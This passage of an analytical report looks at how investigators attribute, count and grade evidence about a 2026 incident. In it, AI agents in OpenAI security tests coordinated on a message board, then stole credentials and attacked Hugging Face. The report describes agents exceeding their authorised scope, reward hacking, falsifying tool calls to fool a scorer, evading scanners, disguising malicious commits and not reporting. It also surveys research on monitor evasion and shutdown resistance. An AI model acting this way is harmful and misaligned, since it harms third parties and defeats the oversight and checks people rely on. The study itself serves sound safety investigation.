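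Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file hashes, that defenders use to look for the same attackers. Other companies could have used them to search their own records and perhaps test the attribution. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake doesn't affect the attribution, but it shows why readers wanted evidence beyond the company's own statements.

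Investigators can have good reasons to withhold evidence, because publishing it may expose victims or teach attackers how to avoid detection. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But without the evidence, outsiders have to treat the attribution as an attestation, however confident the company is. Wijk and colleagues use less formal language, but it is more useful to readers because it comes with quotations, sample sizes and reasons for doubt.

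### Proposals made for AI incidents

At least two proposals published in 2026 directly address uncertainty in AI investigations. The most explicit, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, ties confidence to the investigator's access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data, grey-box investigators have logs and other records from its use, and black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs. In their worked example, a financial adviser's AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The final report assigns high confidence to the claim about poisoned training data, medium confidence to the account of how the deployed system behaved, and low confidence to the behaviour visible from outside, because the model has since changed.

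Grading by access is a poor substitute for grading the evidence, though it is a reasonable starting point because better access often allows better tests. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's models, yet its server logs were strong evidence of which commands ran on its machines. OpenAI had the most access and also the strongest interest in how the findings looked. If investigators applied the scheme mechanically, the company under investigation would tend to receive the highest grades. The grading, like the rest of the workflow, is untested.

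*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scale. In its template for incident reports, reporters mark certain entries as known, estimated or unknown, including the start, detection and end dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage. The paper also describes an earlier classification system, Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which people label an incident's technical causes as "known" or "potential".

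Such a form is more practical than a likelihood ratio for a first report, because a company could fill it in within days of an incident and update it later. But "known" means known to the reporter, who may be the developer under investigation. The form also has only a general "unknown" box for the suspected causes, which are usually the most disputed part. It would be more useful if it also recorded who checked each entry and against which record.

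## Establishing who communicated and who took part

Findings about participants are harder to grade than findings about events, because an investigator has to tie each agent to its own words and actions. Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Both numbers depend on what counts as a message, an author and a participant.

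### Four claims about a message

To show that one agent influenced another through a message, an investigator has to establish four things, each usually harder than the last.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message exists | An entry in the shared store | The text may be a test or a private note |
| A particular agent wrote it | The command that posted it, in that agent's transcript | The name on the message may be false or ambiguous |
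| Another agent read it | The text in a tool result, then reasoning or an action that refers to it | An agent may download thousands of messages and use a few |
| The reader acted on it | An action that the message explains better than the agent's own task does | Two copies of a model may have the same idea |

Agents sometimes left text in shared storage without addressing anyone. OpenAI found that during training, agents had written notes as memory or to test a system, and that other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone. The founder of the July board also made several test directories before it asked for help. A count of all the entries in the cache would include such tests. An investigator can call an entry a message only if its wording addresses a reader or the writer's reasoning shows that it expected one.

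Names on the board were poor evidence of authorship, even without deception. Agents often built their names from task numbers, and several agents could have the same task, so 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were three different agents. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a collective project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, and that two agents used it with different endings.

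The researchers resolved most of this by tracing messages to transcripts, which made them more confident that a name usually belonged to one agent. An investigator should still trace an important message before attributing it to one agent. The agent's later reasoning can't establish whether it posted the message, because a container reset could erase its memory of having done so.

Reading is harder to establish because agents downloaded messages in bulk. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries on the board was 14 megabytes, or roughly 14 million characters. An agent that fetched the list could hardly have considered every line. Wijk and colleagues counted a read only if the agent did something non-trivial with the message. They also recorded only the ten most important reads in each context window, so an agent may have seen a message even if their data shows no read.

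The history of mailboxes on the board shows how easily an investigator could mistake coincidence for influence. An agent created the first clear personal mailbox at 21:13 on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, 23619E created a mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. Someone who saw only the board might have concluded that 23619E had copied the idea. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that. A transcript shows an agent inspecting another agent's new mailbox and deciding to adopt the convention.

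Coincidences like this are more likely among agents than among people, because hundreds of these agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks. Similar behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of communication than it would be among human suspects.

Even a clear decision to follow a request doesn't prove that the agent carried it out. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to disable its own target program for an experiment and came under pressure to do so. It reasoned that it would keep the promise, but Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether it did. There is better evidence that another agent, 53927, followed through. A fellow agent urged it to try something that might crash it. Agent 53927 agreed and announced the test, and its transcript ended soon afterwards.

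### What the signatures could prove

Signatures on 429 messages provided another kind of evidence about who wrote them. The agents signed with Ed25519, a standard signature method, and an analysis agent checked possible signatures against the 19 public keys on the board.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact text. It can link many messages to one key, but it can't show which run held the key. The board had no authority to vouch for identities, so an impostor who posted a key under another agent's name could have passed every later check. The 19 keys may not belong to 19 agents, since one agent can make several keys and several agents can share one.

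CDA23, the agent that introduced the scheme, signed 90 of the 429 messages. Its transcript was missing from the first set that Wijk and colleagues examined, and they had no time to look for it in the larger one. The signatures therefore link those 90 messages to one another but not to a known run.

Another weakness is that an agent could repost an old signed instruction to go ahead. The signature would still be valid, so readers could spot the repeat only from a time or serial number in the text. The scheme also depended on readers checking the signatures. One agent verified three signed messages and announced the result, but another seems to have trusted a signed instruction without checking it.

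The first of the 19 keys appeared at 07:33 on 13 July, more than a day and a half after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. The signatures therefore cannot help establish who found the Hugging Face credentials, uploaded the malicious dataset or ran the first command.

### Counting messages

OpenAI's copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries, but Wijk and colleagues report "over 70,000 messages and files". Most of the difference comes from file fragments. The table adds up the published categories for 7–13 July and shows how the total depends on the unit counted.

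| Unit | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Entries with the agents' "zz" prefix | 1,118,435 |
| Individual messages, including automated logs | 70,288 |
| Individual messages, excluding automated logs | 67,173 |
| Information, questions and results only | 63,363 |
| Identified files | 5,161 |

The researchers describe the 63,363 as messages in any of their content categories, but the figure leaves out two categories. One is coordination, such as instructions to wait or stop, which is plainly communication. The other is automated logs, which are more debatable because a script may have posted them without the agent composing each one. The published figure of "over 70,000" is correct with or without the logs, provided it includes the coordination messages and files.

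A second method counted about 110,000 messages because it started from what agents tried to post. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important posts and ten most important reads in each context window, and the researchers then matched posts with reads. They estimate that failed matches caused double counting 2–10% of the time. If 10% of the 110,000 were duplicates, about 99,000 would remain, which is about 24,000 more than the table's total for messages and files.

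The researchers attribute most of this excess to failed posts, which could be checked against the server's responses. OpenAI identifies the first successful post on the main board by its status code, 201, so counting responses with that code would separate successes from failures. A failed post is evidence that an agent wanted to communicate, but no other agent could have read it on the board. The researchers' charts of what agents were working on use this larger set, so they are better evidence of how agents' attention shifted than of how many messages they exchanged.

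### Counting participants

Wijk and colleagues report two very different participation rates, about 700 of 1,200 agents and "over 90%" of 533. The rates are compatible because they describe different groups.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | 3.5% if there were 20,000 |
| Agents that used the main board by 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
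| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

Ninety per cent of 533 is about 480 agents, so the other 220 or so participants must have come from the remaining 670 users of the board. About a third of those 670 joined, and many of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack began. A chart in the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues shows that agents who arrived during the attack joined it quickly.

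The 90% figure is the best measure of how agents behaved once they could join. It doesn't predict what a randomly chosen agent in the experiment would do, because agents with harder tasks and larger budgets were more likely to reach the board. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The figure of 1,200 also needs a definition. It is close to 1,196, the number of transcripts OpenAI found by searching for the board's location. If the researchers based their count on that search, it includes agents that read messages but never posted.

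The researchers' classifier counted an agent as taking part in the attack if it attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure or clearly helped the attack in other ways, such as by searching the internet for exposed credentials. By this broad rule, about 20% of agents on the board were already taking part before anyone confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. Some of the agents that joined may have moved on after a short time.

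The rule is reasonable, since an agent that finds a password and shares it has helped with the break-in. But readers who learn that 700 agents "attacked Hugging Face" may picture 700 agents inside its computers. Narrower rules would give lower totals and could exclude important participants:

- Counting only agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's machines would exclude the one whose malicious dataset first exposed the company's secrets.
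- Counting only agents that contacted Hugging Face's servers could exclude organisers. One of the board's main coordinators assigned other agents to explore the company's network.
- Counting only agents that took data from Hugging Face directly would exclude one that read four files of stolen results that another agent had put in a public dataset.

Wijk and colleagues don't give a total for each rule, and readers can't infer one from the number of compromised machines. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, but one agent could control many machines through a shared script, and many agents could use the same machine. A better report would classify each agent by the most serious thing it did and list organisers separately.

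### Attributing the attack to models

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to HPIM and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the transcripts that mentioned the board, 1,074 (about 90%) were from HPIM and 122 (about 10%) were from Sol. These figures imply that roughly 35 of the 122 Sol agents (29%) joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the HPIM agents.

Sol may have been less willing to attack, its agents may have had smaller budgets or stopped earlier, or Sol may have classified its own runs too leniently. An investigator would need to compare agents with similar tasks, budgets and time on the board before concluding that Sol was less willing to attack.

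A small share of the agents can still do serious damage. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to HPIM, but one GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the method for running code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained temporary credentials. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

The list of models also depends on which dates the report covers. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. A report on the whole episode would have to include that model, even though it falls outside the 95–5 split.

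The model labels appear to have come from OpenAI, and the researchers could not run HPIM to compare its behaviour with the transcripts. To check the labels, they would need OpenAI's records of which model answered each request. Those records should identify the exact saved version, because OpenAI shut down several related versions of HPIM after the incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

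The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller attribution problem because it was running the agents itself. In August 2026 it published its *Incident Report* on agents that had acted against real people and organisations during its security tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

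About 8% of runs were therefore affected, even though the number of actions equaled about 16% of the number of runs. The split of 17 to two also does not show that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave, because one run could contain several actions and a comparison would need the number of runs for each model.

Sources describe the 122 runs differently. According to AISI's blog post, as quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI ran one challenge 122 times. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), there were 122 attempts on two challenges. If the attempts were split evenly between two challenges and all ten affected runs came from one of them, about 16% of that challenge's runs were affected.

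The actions also varied greatly in seriousness. A reader's summary posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists setting up email without an account as one event and a multi-stage supply-chain attack as another, so the two count equally in a total of 19.

AISI's word "unsanctioned" also determines what counts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they were forbidden to do there. An investigator who counted only breaches of explicit instructions might get a much lower total. In the OpenAI tests, by contrast, the instructions limited agents to one specified vulnerability.

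Wijk and colleagues also mention, citing AISI's report, that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. If agents in different runs exchanged messages, the ten affected runs may not be independent. AISI controlled the tests, which made it easier to match actions to models, but investigators would still need to check which agents had influenced others.

### Machine, account and person

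In ordinary cybercrime cases, investigators distinguish the machine that sent the traffic, the account in use and the person responsible. Courts can insist on this distinction. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a US appeals court held that owning the internet connection used for an illegal download was not enough to support a copyright claim. Gonzales ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could use the connection.

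Clark and Landau's *Untangling Attribution* (2010) examines the harder case of multistage attacks, in which an intruder takes over one computer and uses it to attack the next. The July agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face through a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They also used Hugging Face users' credentials. An investigator who traced the attack only to the machine or the account would have blamed people who had nothing to do with it.

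Accounts inside OpenAI were also poor evidence of identity. Before Artifactory was rebuilt in early July, many research workloads shared the same credential. After the rebuild, the founder of the main board noted that it could browse the service without logging in. Wijk and colleagues therefore needed transcripts to tell the agents apart.

Investigators can also attribute responsibility for an AI agent's actions to a run, a model or a company. A run is the closest equivalent to the person at the keyboard, but a project can continue after the run ends. The board's founder passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then expanded the work. To understand a decision, an investigator needs the transcript of the run in which the agent made it. Investigators can identify the company without the transcript, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did before any outsider had told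 the individual agents apart.

### Grading "about 700 agents took part"

The claim that about 700 agents took part depends on both a count and a definition of "took part", so it needs more than one grade. The example grades below use the probability terms in Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, and rate confidence separately.

| Version of the claim | Probability | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
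| At least 200 agents helped with the attack, including preparation | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| More than half the agents that used the board helped | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate |
| Between 600 and 900 agents helped | Likely (55–80%) | Low |
| At least 700 agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Moderate |

The first version is false only if more than 500 of the classifier's roughly 700 flags are wrong. That is even less plausible given that roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. OpenAI held both the transcripts and the board, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many of its agents had attacked another company.

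The second version gets a lower grade because it needs a more accurate count, and nobody has published the classifier's error rates. The illustrative corrections made earlier all came to more than half the agents but ranged from about 610 to 1,000, so confidence in the third version is low. The fourth is very unlikely because the 700 includes agents that only searched for credentials or helped in other ways.

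An incident report could word the finding like this: "Several hundred agents almost certainly (95–99%) helped with the attack. An AI classifier flagged about 700, including agents that only searched for credentials." To refine the estimate, investigators could draw 100 of the 1,200 transcripts at random and have two people record the most serious thing each agent did. If 30 of the 100 agents had used stolen credentials or run commands on Hugging Face's machines, the estimate for the whole board would be about 360, plus or minus roughly 100.

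## Establishing motive, awareness and concealment

In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the several hundred agents that helped attack Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how their test's scorer worked. The first public explanation had been that they wanted the test's answers. A developer can keep agents from stealing answers by storing them offline, but that won't stop an agent from studying the scorer in order to fool it, which is an attack on the means by which people check its work.

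### Answers or the scorer

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face more cautiously inferred, in the summary that Schneier quotes, that the agent expected Hugging Face to host the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), published on 31 July, also gave the benchmark's solution as the apparent goal.

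According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets the agents accessed were five datasets containing solutions to challenges from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. This is good evidence that the agents were looking for material about the test rather than customers' data in general. It is weaker evidence that they were looking for answers, because an agent looking for clues about the scorer would have gone to the same datasets.

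Other evidence counts against the simple explanation. More than a day before the attack, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers, called flags. ExploitGym generates each flag from details of the task and a secret value called a seed. Within an hour of the main message board's creation, an agent suggested that the test was using the publicly known default seed. Another agent later extracted a real flag and found it matched the calculated one. From then on, agents could calculate the flag for any task. They were reluctant to submit calculated flags because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way.

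An agent that wanted only the flag therefore had little reason to break into Hugging Face. But "solution" can also mean a working exploit, which might have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined. Many agents were confident that no such exploit existed for their own task. Even those agents could have used other agents' transcripts for technical ideas or for signs of how the scorer had treated earlier attempts.

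The two aims were already hard to separate when the search for credentials began. On the morning of 9 July, the board's founder noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset of another model's CyberGym transcripts, considered asking whether anyone had credentials, and then posted about the dataset. JAN183411, which Wijk and colleagues identify as the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's machines, hoped to find earlier agents' hidden logs. Its reasoning that these "could have novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed is closer to a general hope of finding something useful than to a plan.

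One of the board's main coordinators had a third aim, which was for agents to replace the programs they had to exploit with easier versions. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems supplied those programs and assigned agents to look for a connection, but they found none. The coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is evidence that its stated aim was its real one, because an agent that wanted solutions would have had no reason to stop. However, its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

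OpenAI's August report drew on the outside investigation but still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. It also described attempts to trick the evaluator. OpenAI treats both as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and it didn't need to decide which aim came first to classify them that way.

### How much the motive tags support

The main evidence for the scorer explanation comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour, around 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on 11 July. Analysis agents read them and tagged every reason each attacking agent gave for joining.

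| Reason for joining | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. Of the 100 agents, 97 received the most common tag and 89 received the second most common, so at least 86 received both. For those agents, the tags can't show which aim mattered more. The gap between 97 and 89 reflects only how many agents mentioned each aim.

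The conclusion also depends on how the analysis agent classified motives. It chose one primary motive for each agent, picking the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. If 15 of those 60 belonged in the other group, the split would be even. Wijk and colleagues thought the two motives were often ambiguous, and they did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully. There could also be errors in the other direction, because some of the 30 may have wanted transcripts for clues about the scorer.

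A likelihood ratio shows how much depends on the quality of these labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the agents shared one main aim, either scorer information or solutions. Suppose also that the analysis agent labels 80% of real scorer-seekers correctly, but mislabels 40% of solution-seekers as scorer-seekers. A "scorer" label then has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.40, or 2, in favour of the scorer explanation. A "solutions" label has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. If all 90 labels were independent, the combined ratio would be:

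2^60 × (1/3)^30 ≈ 5,600

The European forensic guideline would call that strong support, but small changes in the assumptions remove nearly all of it.

| Assumption | Combined ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 40% of solution-seekers mislabelled, 90 independent labels | About 5,600 |
| 40% mislabelled, but the labels are worth only nine independent ones | About 2.4 |
| 50% mislabelled, 90 independent labels | About 2.0 |

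The second row is there because similar agents are not independent witnesses. Nearly all of them ran on one model, they had read the same board, and one kind of AI analyst labelled them all. Sixty such agents giving the same reason are more like one witness questioned 60 times than 60 separate witnesses. Nine is only an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured how much independent information the labels contain.

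The peak hour also excludes the agents that started the attack. Those that joined between 8:00 and 9:00 could already have read on the board why Hugging Face was worth attacking, so their reasoning may repeat what they read there. Their reasoning is better evidence of why the attack grew than of why it began. To learn why it began, an investigator should read the transcripts of the board's founder and of the agent that found the credentials, and report their motives separately.

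In the probability terms of the US intelligence standard, it is almost certain (95–99%) that most of the agents attacked to help themselves or other agents cheat on the test. Confidence in this is high because the agents' reasoning, their conduct and both companies' accounts agree. It is likely (55–80%) that more agents in the peak-hour group mainly wanted information about the scorer than mainly wanted solutions. Confidence in this narrower claim will stay low until people have read and labelled a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

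### Chain of thought as evidence

All these labels rest on the agents' chains of thought, so their value depends on how accurately that reasoning reveals what led to an action. Experiments in 2025 gave investigators reason to be careful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

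"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports an experiment that trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model learned to cheat on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the cheat in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating in those five settings.

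However, a model can use such a hint without working anything out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps to use, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clues. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues similarly found that models could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

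In the July incident, the agents' written reasoning is better evidence of how they carried out their plans than of why they joined. Learning to replace its own tool calls took an agent many steps and often failed, so it could hardly have managed without planning in text. But deciding to join an attack that hundreds of other agents had already joined might take only one line, and the reasoning could easily omit the deciding factor, such as a habit learned in training.

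The agents were unusually open about cheating. OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the evaluator. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents reasoning about changing their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. The agents expected a model to read their transcripts but seemed to think it would not look at their reasoning. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning being read, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

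This openness makes the admissions more credible. An agent that doesn't expect the scorer to check its reasoning has little to gain by inventing a plan to cheat there. But an agent that admits to cheating may still leave out some of its reasons or be wrong about what made it act.

Investigators also cannot assume that later models will be as easy to read. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Investigators should therefore test the model involved before treating an omission from its reasoning as evidence. They could add a known influence to a set of similar tasks, select the runs in which it changes the model's behaviour, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning mentions it in 95 of 100 such runs, the omission of a suspected influence is informative, but it means very little if the count is only 25.

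### Testing rival explanations

Rerunning a situation with one element changed can correct a plausible reading of a transcript. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models solving maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut down their computer. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for another explanation for shutdown resistance. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its task. The instructions hadn't made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added a sentence giving the shutdown priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade later reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that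 several models sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the behaviour, but probably not all.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of hidden goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those earlier researchers were quick to see human abilities in striking anecdotes, and better-controlled studies later undermined many of their claims. The paper finds similar faults in research on scheming, including relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, and using words such as "wants" without first testing whether they apply.

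The July investigation drew on more than a thousand transcripts of real misconduct, but it had no control condition for motive. The investigators could see that agents mentioned the scorer before they attacked, but could not tell whether the agents would have attacked anyway.

The rerun proposed earlier could supply the missing control. An investigator would change one element of the text an agent had read, and each explanation predicts a different result.

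| Change to the text | If the agent wanted scorer information | If it wanted solutions | If it was following other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply the scorer's code, including a check of the agent's route to the flag | Joins much less | Little change | Little change |
| Supply the solutions in the private datasets | Little change | Joins much less | Little change |
| Remove other agents' requests and reports of joining | Little change | Little change | Joins much less |

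Telling the agent that the scorer never checks how it got the flag would be a poor test, because the agent could then submit the flag it had calculated and would need neither information about the scorer nor solutions. The last change must keep the information that Hugging Face is open to attack. If the agent joined in 90 of 100 runs with the original text and 40 of 100 runs with a changed version, the estimated effect would be 50 percentage points, give or take about 11.

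Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on HPIM, the main model in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no access to it, and OpenAI stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before it agreed to their investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it made up only about 5% of the attackers and may have acted for different reasons than HPIM.

Without reruns, an investigator can compare the original agents. For example, agents with solvable tasks had more use for a working exploit than agents with impossible ones, so if mostly agents with solvable tasks had joined, that would favour the solutions explanation. But over 90% of the agents already on the board joined, which leaves few non-joiners to compare them with.

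OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and they did more reasoning. This fits the idea that agents cheated when they were stuck, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agents that worked for longer had more time to find the board. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by comparing agents after the same number of steps.

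OpenAI's review of its training runs supports another explanation, that agents learned to break out of bounds when a task was blocked. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library from its behaviour alone. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the code and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post a specific timestamp on a local website that offered no way to do so. It gained full control of the computer, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind HPIM.

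Such a habit is compatible with the other explanations. It could explain why agents kept trying to break into systems, while the scorer explains why they chose Hugging Face. It also fits the 44 peak-hour agents tagged for opportunistic exploration better than either main explanation does.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. This is useful evidence that the setting matters, but OpenAI would have to change the software and the instructions separately to learn which one made the difference.

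Investigators with a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and identifying concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the goal.

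An internal signal for "scorer" in HPIM would show only that the model was representing the idea when it decided to attack. To show that the idea contributed to the decision, an investigator would have to rerun the model with the signal weakened and see whether it attacked less often.

### What the agents knew

Awareness is easier to establish than motive. An agent can know that an attack is forbidden whatever it hopes to gain from it.

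An early press account, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), suggested that the agents lacked this knowledge and might not even have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He pointed out that it had made every destructive request to the cloud services with DryRun, an option that simulates an action without carrying it out.

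The dry runs may have been a sign of caution or of reconnaissance. On services such as Amazon's EC2, a dry run tells users whether they have permission for an action, so an intruder might use it to find out what a stolen credential can do. Hugging Face couldn't tell which explanation was right because it could see the requests but not the reasoning behind them.

The transcripts indicate that the agents knew attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The test instructions specified one vulnerability to use and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another called the attack outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the behaviour as unintended, and saw none conclude that hacking Hugging Face was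 part of the task.

They based this on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from OpenAI's first selection of about 285. A few clear statements are enough to show that some agents knew, but not how many. Even if a scan of 30 random participants found none who thought the attack was allowed, nearly 10% of the 700 participants, or roughly 65, could still have thought so. The written instructions help because they don't depend on the scans, and every agent with an ExploitGym task received them.

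An agent could know it was breaking the rules and still think the company was simulated. At least one agent clearly knew the company was real, because it called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact". Another worried that emailing a "real researcher" for access to a dataset might be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), so it asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email, and the agent that had asked complied.

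These agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, but they rarely did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, yet kept using stolen credentials. These cases are useful evidence of awareness because the agents acted on their concerns as well as mentioning them.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. According to an analysis agent, some thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some told the message board instead. Agents that noted they had no way to report didn't try to find one. This kind of silence shows that agents failed to report what they knew, but it isn't evidence that they were hiding it.

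### Concealment from programs and from people

To establish concealment, an investigator has to identify who or what the agent meant to deceive. The July agents mostly tried to deceive programs. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a secret token, one agent planned to disguise the token. Others looked for internet addresses that Hugging Face wouldn't recognise as proxies, or faked the routine checks that OpenAI's systems made on their containers. Wijk and colleagues describe these efforts as fairly short-sighted, since agents mostly tried to get past whatever blocked their next step.

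The agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts for a similar reason. In every case the researchers saw, the agents said they were tampering to trick the automated scorer. But the scorer and human investigators could have read the same record, so a more ambitious falsification would have misled both. A finding about concealment should therefore state whom the agent meant to deceive, which helps in judging motive, and whom it could have deceived, which helps in judging how far to trust the record.

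Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak. The clearest examples concerned Hugging Face and other outsiders:

- One agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine check.
- Another described a malicious settings file as a "standalone metadata test".
- A third requested access to a dataset from a stolen account that looked well established, because the owner was more likely to approve it.

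An agent also considered keeping a method off the board so that a rush of other agents wouldn't lead to a "service patch". Its motive may have been to avoid people noticing, or only to avoid losing the method.

This evidence is broader than the evidence for awareness. After a small check on their first visit, Wijk and colleagues searched about 285 transcripts for deception of humans, then ran a similar search over the full set. OpenAI's researchers told them that monitors for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, and OpenAI later reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for both searches, and it had already understated one of the clearest examples.

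The 2025 experiments suggest a further reason for caution, which is that simple deception, such as a misleading label on a code change, needs almost no written planning. An elaborate scheme to mislead investigators probably would need it, so finding no such planning in the reasoning is some evidence against one. To look for simple deception, an investigator should compare what agents told people with what they were doing at the time, whether or not their reasoning mentions deception. Commit messages, account names and access requests would be good places to start.

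The grades below are illustrative and keep awareness separate from concealment.

| Claim about the agents in the attack | Probability | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some knew it was outside their task | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| Most knew it was outside their task | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate |
| Many tried to get past automated checks | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| Few tried to deceive people | Likely (55–80%) | Low |

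The last claim gets the lowest grade because it depends on searches having found little. A single well-hidden scheme would matter more than dozens of cases of scanner evasion, and the searches were least likely to turn up such a scheme.

### How examiners and courts infer intent

Cyber forensic examiners usually have no record of an intruder's reasoning, so they infer purpose from what the intruder searched for, copied, destroyed and ignored, and from how the tools worked. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows why they give conduct more weight than stated aims. The malware encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. Ivanov and Mamedov of the security company Kaspersky found in *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* (2017) that the identification code the malware showed each victim was random, so the attackers couldn't have used it to work out a decryption key, even for a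 victim who paid. This strongly suggested that the attackers wanted to destroy data.

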